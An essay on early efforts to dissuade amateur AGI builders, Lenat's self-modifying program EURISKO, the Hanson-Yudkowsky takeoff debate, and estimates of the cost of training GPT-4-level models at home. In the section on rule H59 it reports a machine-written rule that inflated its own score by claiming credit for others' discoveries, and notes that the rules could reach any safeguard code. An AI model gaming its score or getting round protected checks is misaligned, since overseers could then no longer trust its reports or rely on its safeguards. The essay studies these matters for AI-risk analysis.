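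The rule against relying on secrecy for security works for ordinary software because defenders can use the published information. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a web browser, its makers can repair it, and most users come to no harm in the meantime. Publishing an AGI technique helps defenders in the same way if AGIs improve slowly and several exist at once. If the first AGI to take off determines the outcome, publishing helps only if careful developers finish first. The commenter admitted that he had not studied the question for long.

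Another reader suggested that if Yudkowsky wrote up what he had learned about precise self-modification, bright young programmers might work on that instead of EURISKO. Yudkowsky answered that he had written about some of the concepts but still had to collect the posts on one page. Someone later asked whether the posts had ever gone up and was pointed to "Lawful intelligence". So a programmer willing to drop EURISKO in 2009 had no very clear alternative.

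He would also have had to give up some of the fun. One commenter suspected that people liked ad hoc methods because they could imagine their work suddenly paying off in a "thrilling discovery". A formal theory advances in small steps, which makes such a discovery harder to imagine.

The proposal soon stalled. "You may stop worrying for the moment," its author wrote, explaining that he still couldn't follow the program after half an hour with Lenat's papers and that rebuilding it would be "a big creative endeavor". He did not give Yudkowsky's warning as the reason.

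The missing code discouraged him more than the argument did, which is the best evidence in any of these cases that withholding code can work. But he was only trying casually, and a determined programmer could have tried to work out what the papers left out. A LessWrong post from October 2013 was about replicating one of EURISKO's successes with publicly known techniques.

In 2018 the institute, by then renamed MIRI, applied the same caution to its own research and stopped publishing much of it by default, to prevent misuse. The policy may have kept some useful ideas from careless builders, but it also left careful builders with less of the theory that Yudkowsky had told them to wait for.

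### Advice for someone who will build anyway

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong asked LessWrong readers for advice to pass on to a friend who was about to start programming an AI. They could tell the friend to stop or, assuming he would go ahead anyway, try to make him more careful.

Safety advocates had little to offer him. If Yudkowsky was right that Friendly AI would take several geniuses a decade or more, one man could hardly finish that work before he started building. The institute had published *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* for AI researchers in June 2001, and *Creating Friendly AI* had proposed precautions such as a hardware record of the program's actions. Nobody had tested these ideas on a program that needed safeguards.

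Partial advice has a drawback, because it can make a builder feel that he has dealt with the danger. Suppose that good advice would halve the risk if Armstrong's friend went ahead with his project. If the advice also reassured him enough to raise the chance of his going ahead from 40 to 80 per cent, the total risk would not change. If he was already 90 per cent likely to go ahead, the advice would cut the total risk by at least 44 per cent, even if it made him certain to do so. He was about to begin, so helping him to be careful was probably the better choice. There seems to be no account of what he built.

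By 2012, LessWrong readers were passing the institute's warning on to newcomers on their own initiative. When a programmer called olalonde said he was working on AGI, somebody answered that most people on the site would tell him to stop immediately until he could be reasonably sure the result would be safe.

The same commenter compared the two plans. Olalonde meant to work out how to build an AGI, make a reasonably clever one as a proof of concept, and then decide how to make later ones safe. The institute wanted to solve safety before anyone built the first AGI. The commenter wrote that the institute assumed practically any AGI would improve itself far beyond human ability, and that on that assumption olalonde's proof of concept was "a machine that's guaranteed to eat us all".

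Olalonde replied that nobody had yet built a program as intelligent as a monkey, and that he would start to worry when his matched a five-year-old child. The commenter warned him that a program able to rewrite its own code might go from monkey to "quasi-godlike" before he noticed. Olalonde pointed out that people can't rewrite their own minds and monkeys can't program at all, so he saw no reason to expect more from a machine of similar intelligence. The commenter answered that nobody had designed people to rewrite themselves, but most serious builders seemed to want their programs to do so.

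Both had a point. A program that can't program gains nothing from access to its own code. But a five-year-old's ability is the wrong threshold to watch for, since a machine might be far worse than a child at most things and still be very good at programming. Olalonde would have done better to start worrying when his program could make useful changes to itself.

The commenter who delivered this warning didn't believe it himself. He called the institute's worries "way overblown" and admitted that he might be caricaturing them. Another reader asked whether the institute thought every AGI would take off, or only that the chance was too high to ignore given how much harm it could do. In answering, the commenter realized he had been using "AI" and "AGI" interchangeably.

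So olalonde first heard the claim in its strongest form, from somebody who rejected it, and he agreed that it was overblown. A more modest version would have been harder to dismiss. Goertzel had complained about the slide from "might" to "almost certainly", and here it gave olalonde an easy reason to carry on, with no sign that he planned to stop.

### Which responses stopped anybody

The advocates had tried five kinds of response. In several cases they used more than one.

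| Response | Main cases | Builders who stopped because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Webmind, the builder with the fitness metric | Possibly one |
| Deterrence | Novamente, the EURISKO proposal, olalonde | None known |
| Advice | The 2001 guidelines, Armstrong's friend | Stopping was not the aim |
| Recruitment | The call for programmers, Goertzel's appointment | None known |
| Withholding code | EURISKO, MIRI's policy of 2018 | One, for the time being |

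No builder with a team and money gave up a project because of a warning. After Yudkowsky said that Goertzel's success would be fatal, Goertzel organized AGI conferences and edited books on the subject between 2005 and 2007, and he founded OpenCog in 2008. In 2025 he still thought the most important task was to raise AGIs well, rather than to prevent them.

A few people did stop after thinking the matter through for themselves, including Yudkowsky and the commenter in the EURISKO thread. The commenter lost interest in ad hoc AGI once he began to think seriously about Friendly AI. He seems to have been influenced by the advocates' ideas without anyone singling him out. However, he had also come to believe that ad hoc projects were very likely a dead end "even for destroying the world", so by his own estimate his quitting had prevented very little.

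This tally probably misses some successes, because programmers who read the warnings and dropped their plans before telling anyone would not show up on the mailing lists. The young researcher whom rwallace worried about, who takes a job at a games company instead of rebuilding EURISKO, would be one such case.

### Whether the warnings sped AGI up

Warning people that a machine could decide the future of the world also suggests to them that it might be worth building. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, quoted the post and interpreted it as a retort to a critic. Altman added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took it seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

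Altman helped found OpenAI, so he has first-hand knowledge of why its founders started it. His claim about DeepMind is less reliable, because he was not a founder there and didn't say how Yudkowsky had helped it. One plausible route is the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute started in 2006 to bring AI researchers together with entrepreneurs. The investor Peter Thiel had joined the institute's board of advisers that February. Nobody could know whether Yudkowsky had done "more than anyone else", and Altman had a motive to say so because Yudkowsky had criticized his company.

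Yudkowsky's warnings did not deter Shane Legg, though the debate may have made him more careful without slowing him down. Legg argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He did not need Yudkowsky to interest him in AGI, because he had already suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel for a book. He had also thought about Friendly AI enough to object that solving it first would take too long.

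Goertzel argues that frightening people about AGI will drive the work underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous builders, or lead to regulations that give control to a small elite. None of the builders in these cases went underground, and most kept discussing their work in public with the people who had warned them.

It is very hard to say what would have happened without the warnings. If DeepMind's founders had a 50 per cent chance of finding money just as soon without Yudkowsky, a 30 per cent chance of needing another year, and a 20 per cent chance of needing another five, then he brought the company forward by 1.3 years on average. He brought AGI forward by much less if a rival would have done similar work in the meantime. Other equally reasonable guesses give anything from zero to several years.

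Even a small effect on companies could outweigh a large one on hobbyists. Suppose the warnings stopped 500 home projects, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. That would have lowered the total risk by about 0.05 percentage points. If the warnings also made it 2 percentage points more likely that somebody would start a company with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, that would have added 0.1 points. But if a company started because of the warnings took the place of a rival with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the warnings would have lowered the risk by another 0.1 points instead.

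## What EURISKO shows about self-improvement on small computers

People who argued about whether a home project could improve itself out of control often cited EURISKO, a program that had at least begun to improve itself. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 proposal to rebuild it, opens with Yudkowsky's remark that EURISKO was perhaps "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built".

EURISKO was not an amateur project, since Douglas Lenat was a Stanford professor funded by Xerox and two American military research agencies. He ran it on the Xerox 1100, a personal computer built for the programming language Lisp. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a magazine profile, describes EURISKO running on dozens of machines at Xerox's research centre. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, wrote only that he left it running overnight on "one or more". Even so, a few people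 built it and it ran on machines meant for one user, so it is a better guide to what a small project might do than most of the examples people argued about.

### Frames, tasks and worth

EURISKO grew out of AM, a 1976 program that explored mathematics by modifying concepts it already had. AM used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try next. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat described such rules as "compiled hindsight". AM could not invent good new heuristics when it reached an unfamiliar subject, so Lenat designed EURISKO to look for heuristics as well as concepts.

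The program stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots. The journalist George Johnson, writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, compared a frame to a box with slots full of information about the concept. Some of the slots for the energy gun, a weapon in the science-fiction game Traveller, looked like this:

| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Offensive weapon, defensive weapon, physical game object | The groups it belongs to |
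| AttackInfo | The name of another frame | Where to find its chance of hitting |
| Worth | 100, down from 500 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400, down from 500 | How useful the frame has been to EURISKO |

Both worth scores ran from 0 to 1,000. EURISKO lowered MyWorth because it had looked for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little. It lowered Worth because, in dozens of simulated battles, ships with enough armour were immune to energy guns, and the ships carrying the guns lost.

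EURISKO also derived a rule from those battles against carrying many weapons that, like energy guns, cannot hit anything at long range. The reasoning was mistaken, because range was not the main problem with energy guns, but Lenat thought the rule was a good one anyway.

Each broad topic, such as games or number theory, had an agenda, a list of tasks, each with a priority rating and reasons for doing it. EURISKO chose a topic and checked whether the reasons for its top task still held. If the task's rating dropped below that of the next one, EURISKO moved it down the list and checked again. It then collected the rules that might help with the chosen task and ran them until they finished or time ran out. Afterwards it recorded what happened. If the task had failed, it could add new tasks that might make the first one possible.

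### One rule altered and rejected

Rules were frames too, with their own slots and worth, so EURISKO could apply one rule to another. Each rule had a quick test of whether it might be relevant, followed by a slower test of whether it really was. Lenat described what happened to a rule called H12:

1. H12 had worked many times. Another rule recommended generalizing anything with such a record, so EURISKO added that task to an agenda.
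2. When EURISKO reached the task, one of its rules found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND. EURISKO made a copy of H12 with OR in that place.
3. The copy passed the quick test much more often, but it passed the slower test no more often than H12 had.
4. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in a test of this kind. Another said never to generalize a quick test, and a third said never to change the main connective in any slot.
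5. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and kept a record of the results. It permanently kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

Lenat gave no figures for H12, but an invented example shows why the change was bad. Suppose that, out of 1,000 situations, each of the quick test's two conditions holds in 100 and both hold in 10. EURISKO runs the slower test 10 times if the conditions are joined by AND, but 190 times if they are joined by OR. If the rule is relevant in the same 8 situations either way, wasted slow tests rise from 2 to 182.

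EURISKO did improve itself here, because it became less likely to make the same bad change to another rule. This saved some time, but it didn't help the program find a good change.

### The rule that took the credit

H59, one of the first rules EURISKO wrote, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made the rule so valuable. He monitored it and found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

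This kind of cheating was particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not modify.

Another of EURISKO's rules was that all machine-written rules were terrible and that the program should delete them. By luck, this rule was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

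H59 is an actual example of what Yudkowsky disliked about ad hoc self-modification. EURISKO kept a useless rule because its score was high, and this did not require a very intelligent program. Goertzel could cite the same episode in favour of learning by building, since Lenat discovered the fault by running the program and then repaired it. But Lenat found the fault partly because H59's score was so high that he looked into it. He might have missed a rule that inflated its score less, and a much more capable program might have found a way around the protected code.

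### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO became famous mostly through a Traveller competition called Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under rules that filled about 200 pages. The choice of ships mattered much more than tactics in battle. Lenat estimated that each ship had about 50 features with about 10 options each, which gives roughly 10^50 possible ships.

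Lenat added 146 concepts to EURISKO by hand, including the energy gun, which he entered on 4 June 1981, a month before that year's tournament. He also supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet at random, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into design rules, tested them against earlier battles, and used the rules that passed to guide later changes. By the time Lenat wrote his paper, the program had used 1,300 hours of computing time on Traveller. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes to simulate, so it could have simulated at most about 39,000.

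One rule that emerged was to choose nearly extreme designs. EURISKO's final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships allowed, and 75 of them were slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 giant ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical first exchange, EURISKO's side lost about 15 ships, or 16 per cent of its fleet, while the opponent lost 5, or 25 per cent. After four exchanges, EURISKO's side had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

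EURISKO also found a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit, after a lifeboat outlasted the rest of a bad fleet. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, he could leave this ship at the front, repair the others behind it and effectively start again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

The organizers banned repairs the next year. They also seem to have raised the permitted level of technology each year, so Lenat's victory may not explain all the changes. EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships, whereas the main ships in its previous fleet had been slow and armoured. One commenter in the 2009 thread argued that the new fleet used substantially the same strategy and showed only that the program had learned to play a game. He was wrong about the design, but the rules that carried over were about Traveller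 fleets, so they are weak evidence that EURISKO had become better at learning in general.

Lenat said he looked forward to the 1983 tournament, but he did not compete. Accounts differ on whether the organizers asked him to stay away or he withdrew after they threatened to end the competition.

### How much of the victory belonged to EURISKO

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. After about every 12 hours of computing, he removed the rules he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. EURISKO produced all the unusual designs and identified most of them as valuable. Lenat identified the rest, and he caught some errors that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time.

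The split was his impression, and he had no way to measure it. His daily editing matters more to the question of runaway improvement, because a program that needs its author to throw out bad rules every morning can't improve much faster than he can read them.

He also conceded that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rules and had learned little about real naval design. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

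*Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a LessWrong post from October 2013, proposed testing whether EURISKO had been special. The novice programmer who wrote it suspected that anyone who could simulate many battles on a computer would have found a winning fleet. He wanted to try ordinary machine learning and evolutionary methods, and reasoned that if they failed, there might be something unusual about EURISKO.

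He planned to judge success by comparing his program's fleet with Lenat's, which he found and copied into the thread. Other readers suggested that most of EURISKO's advantage might have come from automating the dice and bookkeeping, and that Lenat had played to exploit the rules while others were role-playing. The discussion ended without anyone reporting a finished program, so the proposed replication can't be counted as a failure.

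Lenat's paper reports that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar though less extreme fleet, which suggests that a person could find most of the strategy without EURISKO. But it also reports that the game's designers had already used a computer model to look for the best fleet and had arrived at about 20 giant ships. Having a computer was therefore not enough to find the strategy, although a program simpler than EURISKO might have found it by simulating whole battles.

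### What it could change about itself

EURISKO worked on several subjects besides Traveller, including its own code. The results varied greatly:

| What EURISKO tried to improve | Result |
|---|---|
| Its knowledge of mathematics | In about 500 hours, 11 valuable rules and 7 useful kinds of slot, but no powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory |
| Designs for microcircuits | Some novel devices and design rules, with about one interesting device in every 500 plausible ones |
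| Pieces of its own Lisp code | Occasional improvements, but mostly useless changes or bugs |
| The code that controlled what it did next | Bugs every time |

In Lisp, EQUAL tests whether two things have the same contents, and EQ is a faster, stricter test of whether they are the same object. EURISKO found that trying EQ first made EQUAL faster, which exposed a small fault in Xerox's version of Lisp. It then replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements were wrong because the program needed to compare contents.

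The microcircuit work also depended on human help, because people, not EURISKO, found a better way to describe the problem. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported that three experiments had produced some novel designs. According to Lenat, EURISKO began by modelling how electric charges moved through a material, until Gibbons, an electronics expert, decided that this was too detailed and the team switched to paths of conduction.

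### Why it stalled

Lenat thought success depended on how a program represented concepts. AM defined each mathematical concept with a short piece of Lisp. Its two-line definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. If AM changed "set" to "list", it got a sensible definition of a list of lists. Lisp is so close to mathematics that such small changes often produced something meaningful. As AM's definitions grew from two lines to half a page, fewer of its changes worked.

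Lenat and Brown (1983) recalled in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that getting AM to study heuristics the way it studied mathematics was much harder than it had first seemed. The first versions of EURISKO stored each rule as two large blocks of code, some more than a page long, and changing them at random almost always made them worse. Lenat spent much of the next six years dividing the blocks among dozens of more specific slots. For example, many rules finished by printing something, so he gave printing its own slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO began to produce useful rules.

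A longer block of code is much less likely to still work after a change. Suppose each line has a 90 per cent chance of still working, independently of the others. A 3-line block then still works about 73 per cent of the time, but a 60-line block only about 0.2 per cent. Real code doesn't behave this neatly, but Lenat saw the same pattern.

EURISKO could invent some of the new slots that new subjects needed, and it defined about one for every seven rules it found. Lenat thought it would eventually waste its time on useless changes unless its vocabulary of slots kept growing. In a passage from his paper with Brown, quoted in *Doug Lenat* (2023), he called the search for suitable representations "just as serious" a bottleneck as building tools for people to enter knowledge.

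All this explains why AM and the early versions of EURISKO stopped making useful discoveries. In his 1983 paper, Lenat treated the later version as a success that needed more work. He then turned to Cyc, which he had originally intended as an assistant to EURISKO. Cyc was an attempt to give a computer everyday knowledge, so the move suggests he had come to see a lack of knowledge as another obstacle.

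Yudkowsky had argued before the 2009 thread that EURISKO lacked "insight", meaning abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. It could change its rules, and the rules for changing rules, but each improvement led to too few others to keep the process going. In his comparison with a nuclear reactor, the average number of further improvements from each one stayed below one.

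The two accounts are compatible, because a poor vocabulary and a lack of abstract knowledge would each leave a program making few useful changes. But Lenat's account implies that EURISKO could have gone on improving if it had kept inventing suitable slots, whereas Yudkowsky's implies that it needed a different kind of understanding. Nobody tested either remedy on EURISKO, so we can't tell from its failure which account was right.

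Other researchers did little to settle the matter. On Usenet, Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because no follow-up studies had established why it worked or failed. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AI researchers usually abandoned a program after a few impressive examples, and that Lenat was unusual in trying to explain AM's problems. Both complaints also apply to EURISKO, because researchers did very little to check it despite the great admiration it attracted.

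### The recovered code

Lenat did not release EURISKO's code during his lifetime, and some readers doubted that it had done what he claimed. One commenter in the 2009 thread suspected a "mechanical Turk", referring to the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Others thought a newcomer could not have won two tournaments in a row without some real help from a computer. A later commenter was rebuilding AM for chess from Lenat's thesis and said it was going well, but he had found no equally precise description of EURISKO.

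The code turned up in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) recounts how a discussion of Lenat's thesis led to the discovery. The thesis names the files to copy to "steal AM". White_Flame searched for those names and found Lenat's old directory in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. A password had protected the directory while Lenat was alive. It contained AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller, though the EURISKO and Traveller files were harder to separate from the rest.

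A user called seveno4 then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat had used. seveno4 published the code in *EURISKO*, with instructions for compiling and starting it. Anyone can now look in the code for the main loop that the 2009 proposer couldn't find in Lenat's papers.

The discovery of the Stanford copy makes it very hard to claim that EURISKO never existed. It doesn't settle how much of the Traveller victory was Lenat's work rather than the program's. The copy may also not be the version that won, because Lenat did the tournament runs on Xerox machines. Starting the program is much easier than reproducing its results, and neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports that it has designed a winning fleet since its recovery.

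Yudkowsky was glad in 2009 that the code was unpublished, but its release has had no known harmful effect. This is weak evidence against his worry about what people might build from it, because by 2023 anyone who wanted to build an AGI had much more powerful methods.

### What one program can show about a hard takeoff

EURISKO shows that being able to rewrite its own rules doesn't guarantee that a program will improve faster and faster. It wrote useful rules, a few of which improved the way it wrote others, but its progress still slowed. This also weakens the case for alarm about a home project merely because its author calls it self-improving.

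The evidence about more capable programs is much weaker. EURISKO never managed to change its control code without breaking it, so it lacked an ability that a hard takeoff would probably require. We can infer little from its failure about a program that could understand its own code and repair the bugs. A single case is also weak evidence of how often such programs would take off. If we start from even odds between "one in ten of them takes off" and "none of them does", observing one harmless program lowers the probability of the first claim only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

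Slow computers were another limitation. Lenat noted that testing a rule took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because EURISKO might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the rule helped. If testing a fleet takes 10 minutes, testing a rule for designing fleets on a dozen fleets takes two hours, and testing a rule for improving such rules on a dozen of them takes a day. A computer a thousand times as fast would finish that last test in about a minute and a half. Faster hardware could remove this delay, but it would not make a larger share of the changes useful.

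The most informative figure would be how many further improvements each improvement led to. EURISKO found 11 valuable rules in about 500 hours of mathematics. If those rules had helped it find 15 more in the next 500 hours, its progress would have been speeding up, but if they had helped it find only 5, its progress would have been slowing toward a stop. Lenat reported only the total. Someone could now measure this by running the recovered program without editing its rules each morning and counting the new rules that each valuable rule helps it find.

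## Whether a small project can afford general intelligence

Faster computers would have saved Lenat time but would not have improved the changes EURISKO made. An amateur has to hope that a good enough idea can make up for slow machines. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the more extreme possibility that one small team with the right idea could overtake the rest of the world.

### Engelbart's head start

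In an exchange he and Yudkowsky later published, Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

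The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood long before most people how computer tools could improve one another, and he led a skilled team for years. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up.

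Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because too little of what his team produced helped it produce more. Yudkowsky explained in 2013 that people have built on farming, science and computers but couldn't use the results to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could.

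Suppose a team spends half its time thinking and the other half typing, drawing and looking things up. Tools that make the second half ten times faster would let the team work 1.8 times as fast. Even perfect tools could only double its speed, because the thinking would take as long as before. A program that also sped up the thinking would not have this limit.

Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with tools do. He was right about programs like EURISKO, since Lenat still had to read EURISKO's rules and throw out the bad ones. Yudkowsky's answer applies only once the program does most of the thinking.

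According to Hanson, one competitor can pull far ahead of the rest when resources differ greatly or when designs depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks and shared standards have the opposite effect because they help everyone copy the leader. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to make its next improvement.

Yudkowsky later used China to illustrate the effect of copying. Its economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year while Australia's grew by 3 per cent, and it could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import the genes that gave humans better brains, so they fell further behind. Yudkowsky expected the leading AI project to pull ahead of its rivals as humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees, mainly because he thought self-improvement would bring very large gains. He gave less weight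 to a second reason, that AI designs differed too much for projects to share improvements easily. He respected Hanson's argument that successful methods would reduce this variety, and conceded that sharing had sped up progress in open-source chess programs.

Later evidence supports Hanson on that point. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho compared GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released almost six years later, and thought their algorithms did not look that different. Shared methods make it easier for an amateur to follow the leaders and harder to get ahead of them, particularly when the leaders also have far more money.

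### How clever a self-improving program must be

Good's intelligence explosion started with a machine far more intelligent than any person. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an explosion would need much less. Neither natural selection nor human engineers had started one by then. Natural selection produced human minds without foresight, though by one estimate this took between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms. Human engineers are far more intelligent than natural selection, but they had worked on AI for only about sixty years.

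Yudkowsky thought a program might start a cycle of self-improvement while it was significantly less intelligent than a computer scientist, if it tried many more changes than a person could and searched much more efficiently than natural selection. It could also use each improvement in its next search, whereas natural selection did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan later mutations.

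He thought the threshold probably lay somewhere between an improved optimizing compiler, which would be far too little, and the machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, working very fast and on many problems at once, which would be enough if anything was.

Programs keep setting records for how much they search at a given level of intelligence, or how intelligent they are for a given amount of search. Yudkowsky thought each new record had much less than a 50 per cent chance of starting an explosion, but that the chance that at least one would do so in the coming decades was much higher. He based this on Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. After 98 failures, the rule gives a 1 per cent chance of success on the next try and about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in the next 100.

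The rule would give the same odds for anything that had failed 98 times, including something impossible. It is a way of expressing ignorance, and Yudkowsky presented it that way. He also described a less alarming possibility, in which an AI is no better at improving AIs than a mouse would be at improving mice. Human programmers would then have to improve the AI themselves until it was good at computer science.

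None of this establishes what an amateur's attempt would require. Brute force is certainly too slow, since even if testing an organism took only one operation, a home machine performing 10^14 operations a second would need more than 300 million years to test 10^30 organisms. The builder needs an idea that makes nearly all of that search unnecessary, and Yudkowsky did not estimate how likely one person was to find it.

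### GPT-4 on a home machine

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gives a more concrete idea of the computation required. Few people called it a general mind, but it could converse on most subjects, which no amateur's own program had managed. Its training took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a database of large training runs.

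If a home machine with a good graphics card performs 10^14 useful operations a second, it performs about 3.2 × 10^21 in a year and would need about 6,300 years to train GPT-4. This assumes the model would fit in the machine's memory, which it almost certainly would not.

The builder could rent faster machines instead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, discusses nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, the price of renting eight Nvidia H100 chips for three hours. Karpathy estimated that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train GPT-2.

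If one H100 does as much useful work as four of the assumed home machines, a home machine could train nanochat in four days. At Karpathy's rental price, a year of the home machine's work would cost about $6,700, and training GPT-4 would cost about $42 million. A hobbyist can therefore afford to repeat OpenAI's work from 2019, but not its training of GPT-4.

These prices leave out failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run. It puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and projects about $9 billion for 2025. A project can skip most of the experiments by following a published recipe, but there is no recipe to follow for a new kind of mind.

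A project whose members worked for free would still face most of the cost of developing a leading model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that research staff account for 22 to 33 per cent of that cost, excluding shares in the company. Most of the rest goes on hardware.

The large companies' computing capacity is also growing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Lee expected a Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

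### How fast the cost is falling

Each year, better methods reduce the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model. Researchers have defended estimates that the number falls to a third each year and that it falls to a sixteenth. At the slower rate, it will take about 8 years before the home machine can train GPT-4's equivalent in one year of running time, and at the faster rate about 3 years.

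Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the threefold rate from language models of 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster progress between 2023 and 2025. For each of several levels of ability, its author fitted a trend line to the models that had reached that level with less computing than any before them. The median line showed the computing needed falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement gave 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year but thought anything from 2 to 200 was plausible.

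These faster rates measure how cheaply people can reproduce an existing ability. They are relevant to an amateur who wants to match GPT-4, but not to one who wants to build the first general mind.

By 2026 Ho's best guess was about 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. Many of the lines rest on only a handful of models, and one produced an absurd 30,000 times a year. Companies may also tune their models for tests, which would make the gains look larger than they are. Ho's own earlier method had assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and a critic argued that correcting this might cut the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

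The source of the gains matters to an amateur as much as their size. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the improvement comes from better training data. Some of that data consists of answers from larger models. In a method called distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. As Ho recounted, researchers used it to make DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of an older model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the computing. That figure excludes the computing used to train BERT, so an amateur who relies on distillation still depends on a larger project having trained a model first.

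Other gains appear only at a large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main inventions from the period Ho had studied. The inventions they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold, and they estimated that the rest contributed less than another tenfold improvement. The efficiency gain for a small project between 2012 and 2023 was therefore less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

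Most of the difference came from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The older design it replaced needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives another example, a way of saving memory that hardly helps small models but became crucial for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress in algorithms had helped builders with a lot of computing power more than those with little.

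A hundredfold gain in eleven years is about 1.5 times a year, which would mean a wait of more than 20 years for the home machine. That is probably too pessimistic, because a year of computation on that machine is thousands of times larger than the largest of these experiments. For runs about 30 times larger than the home machine's year, the results imply a gain of 2.2 times a year, but Ho pointed out that this requires extrapolating them across five orders of magnitude.

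The fall in price from GPT-2 to nanochat is more useful to a hobbyist, because Karpathy actually trained the cheap model. Byrnes suggested that the 600-fold fall might combine hardware 6 times cheaper, learning methods 5 times better, software 2.5 times better fitted to the hardware, and an 8-fold gain from better data. The split is a guess, but overall the price fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

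| Basis of the estimate | Improvement a year | Wait from 2023 until the home machine can match GPT-4 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Less than 1.5 times | More than 20 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to large models | 2.2 times | 11 years |
| Price of matching GPT-2 | 2.5 times | 10 years |
| Ho and colleagues in 2024 | 3 times | 8 years |
| Ho in 2026 | 10 times | 4 years |
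| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2 years |

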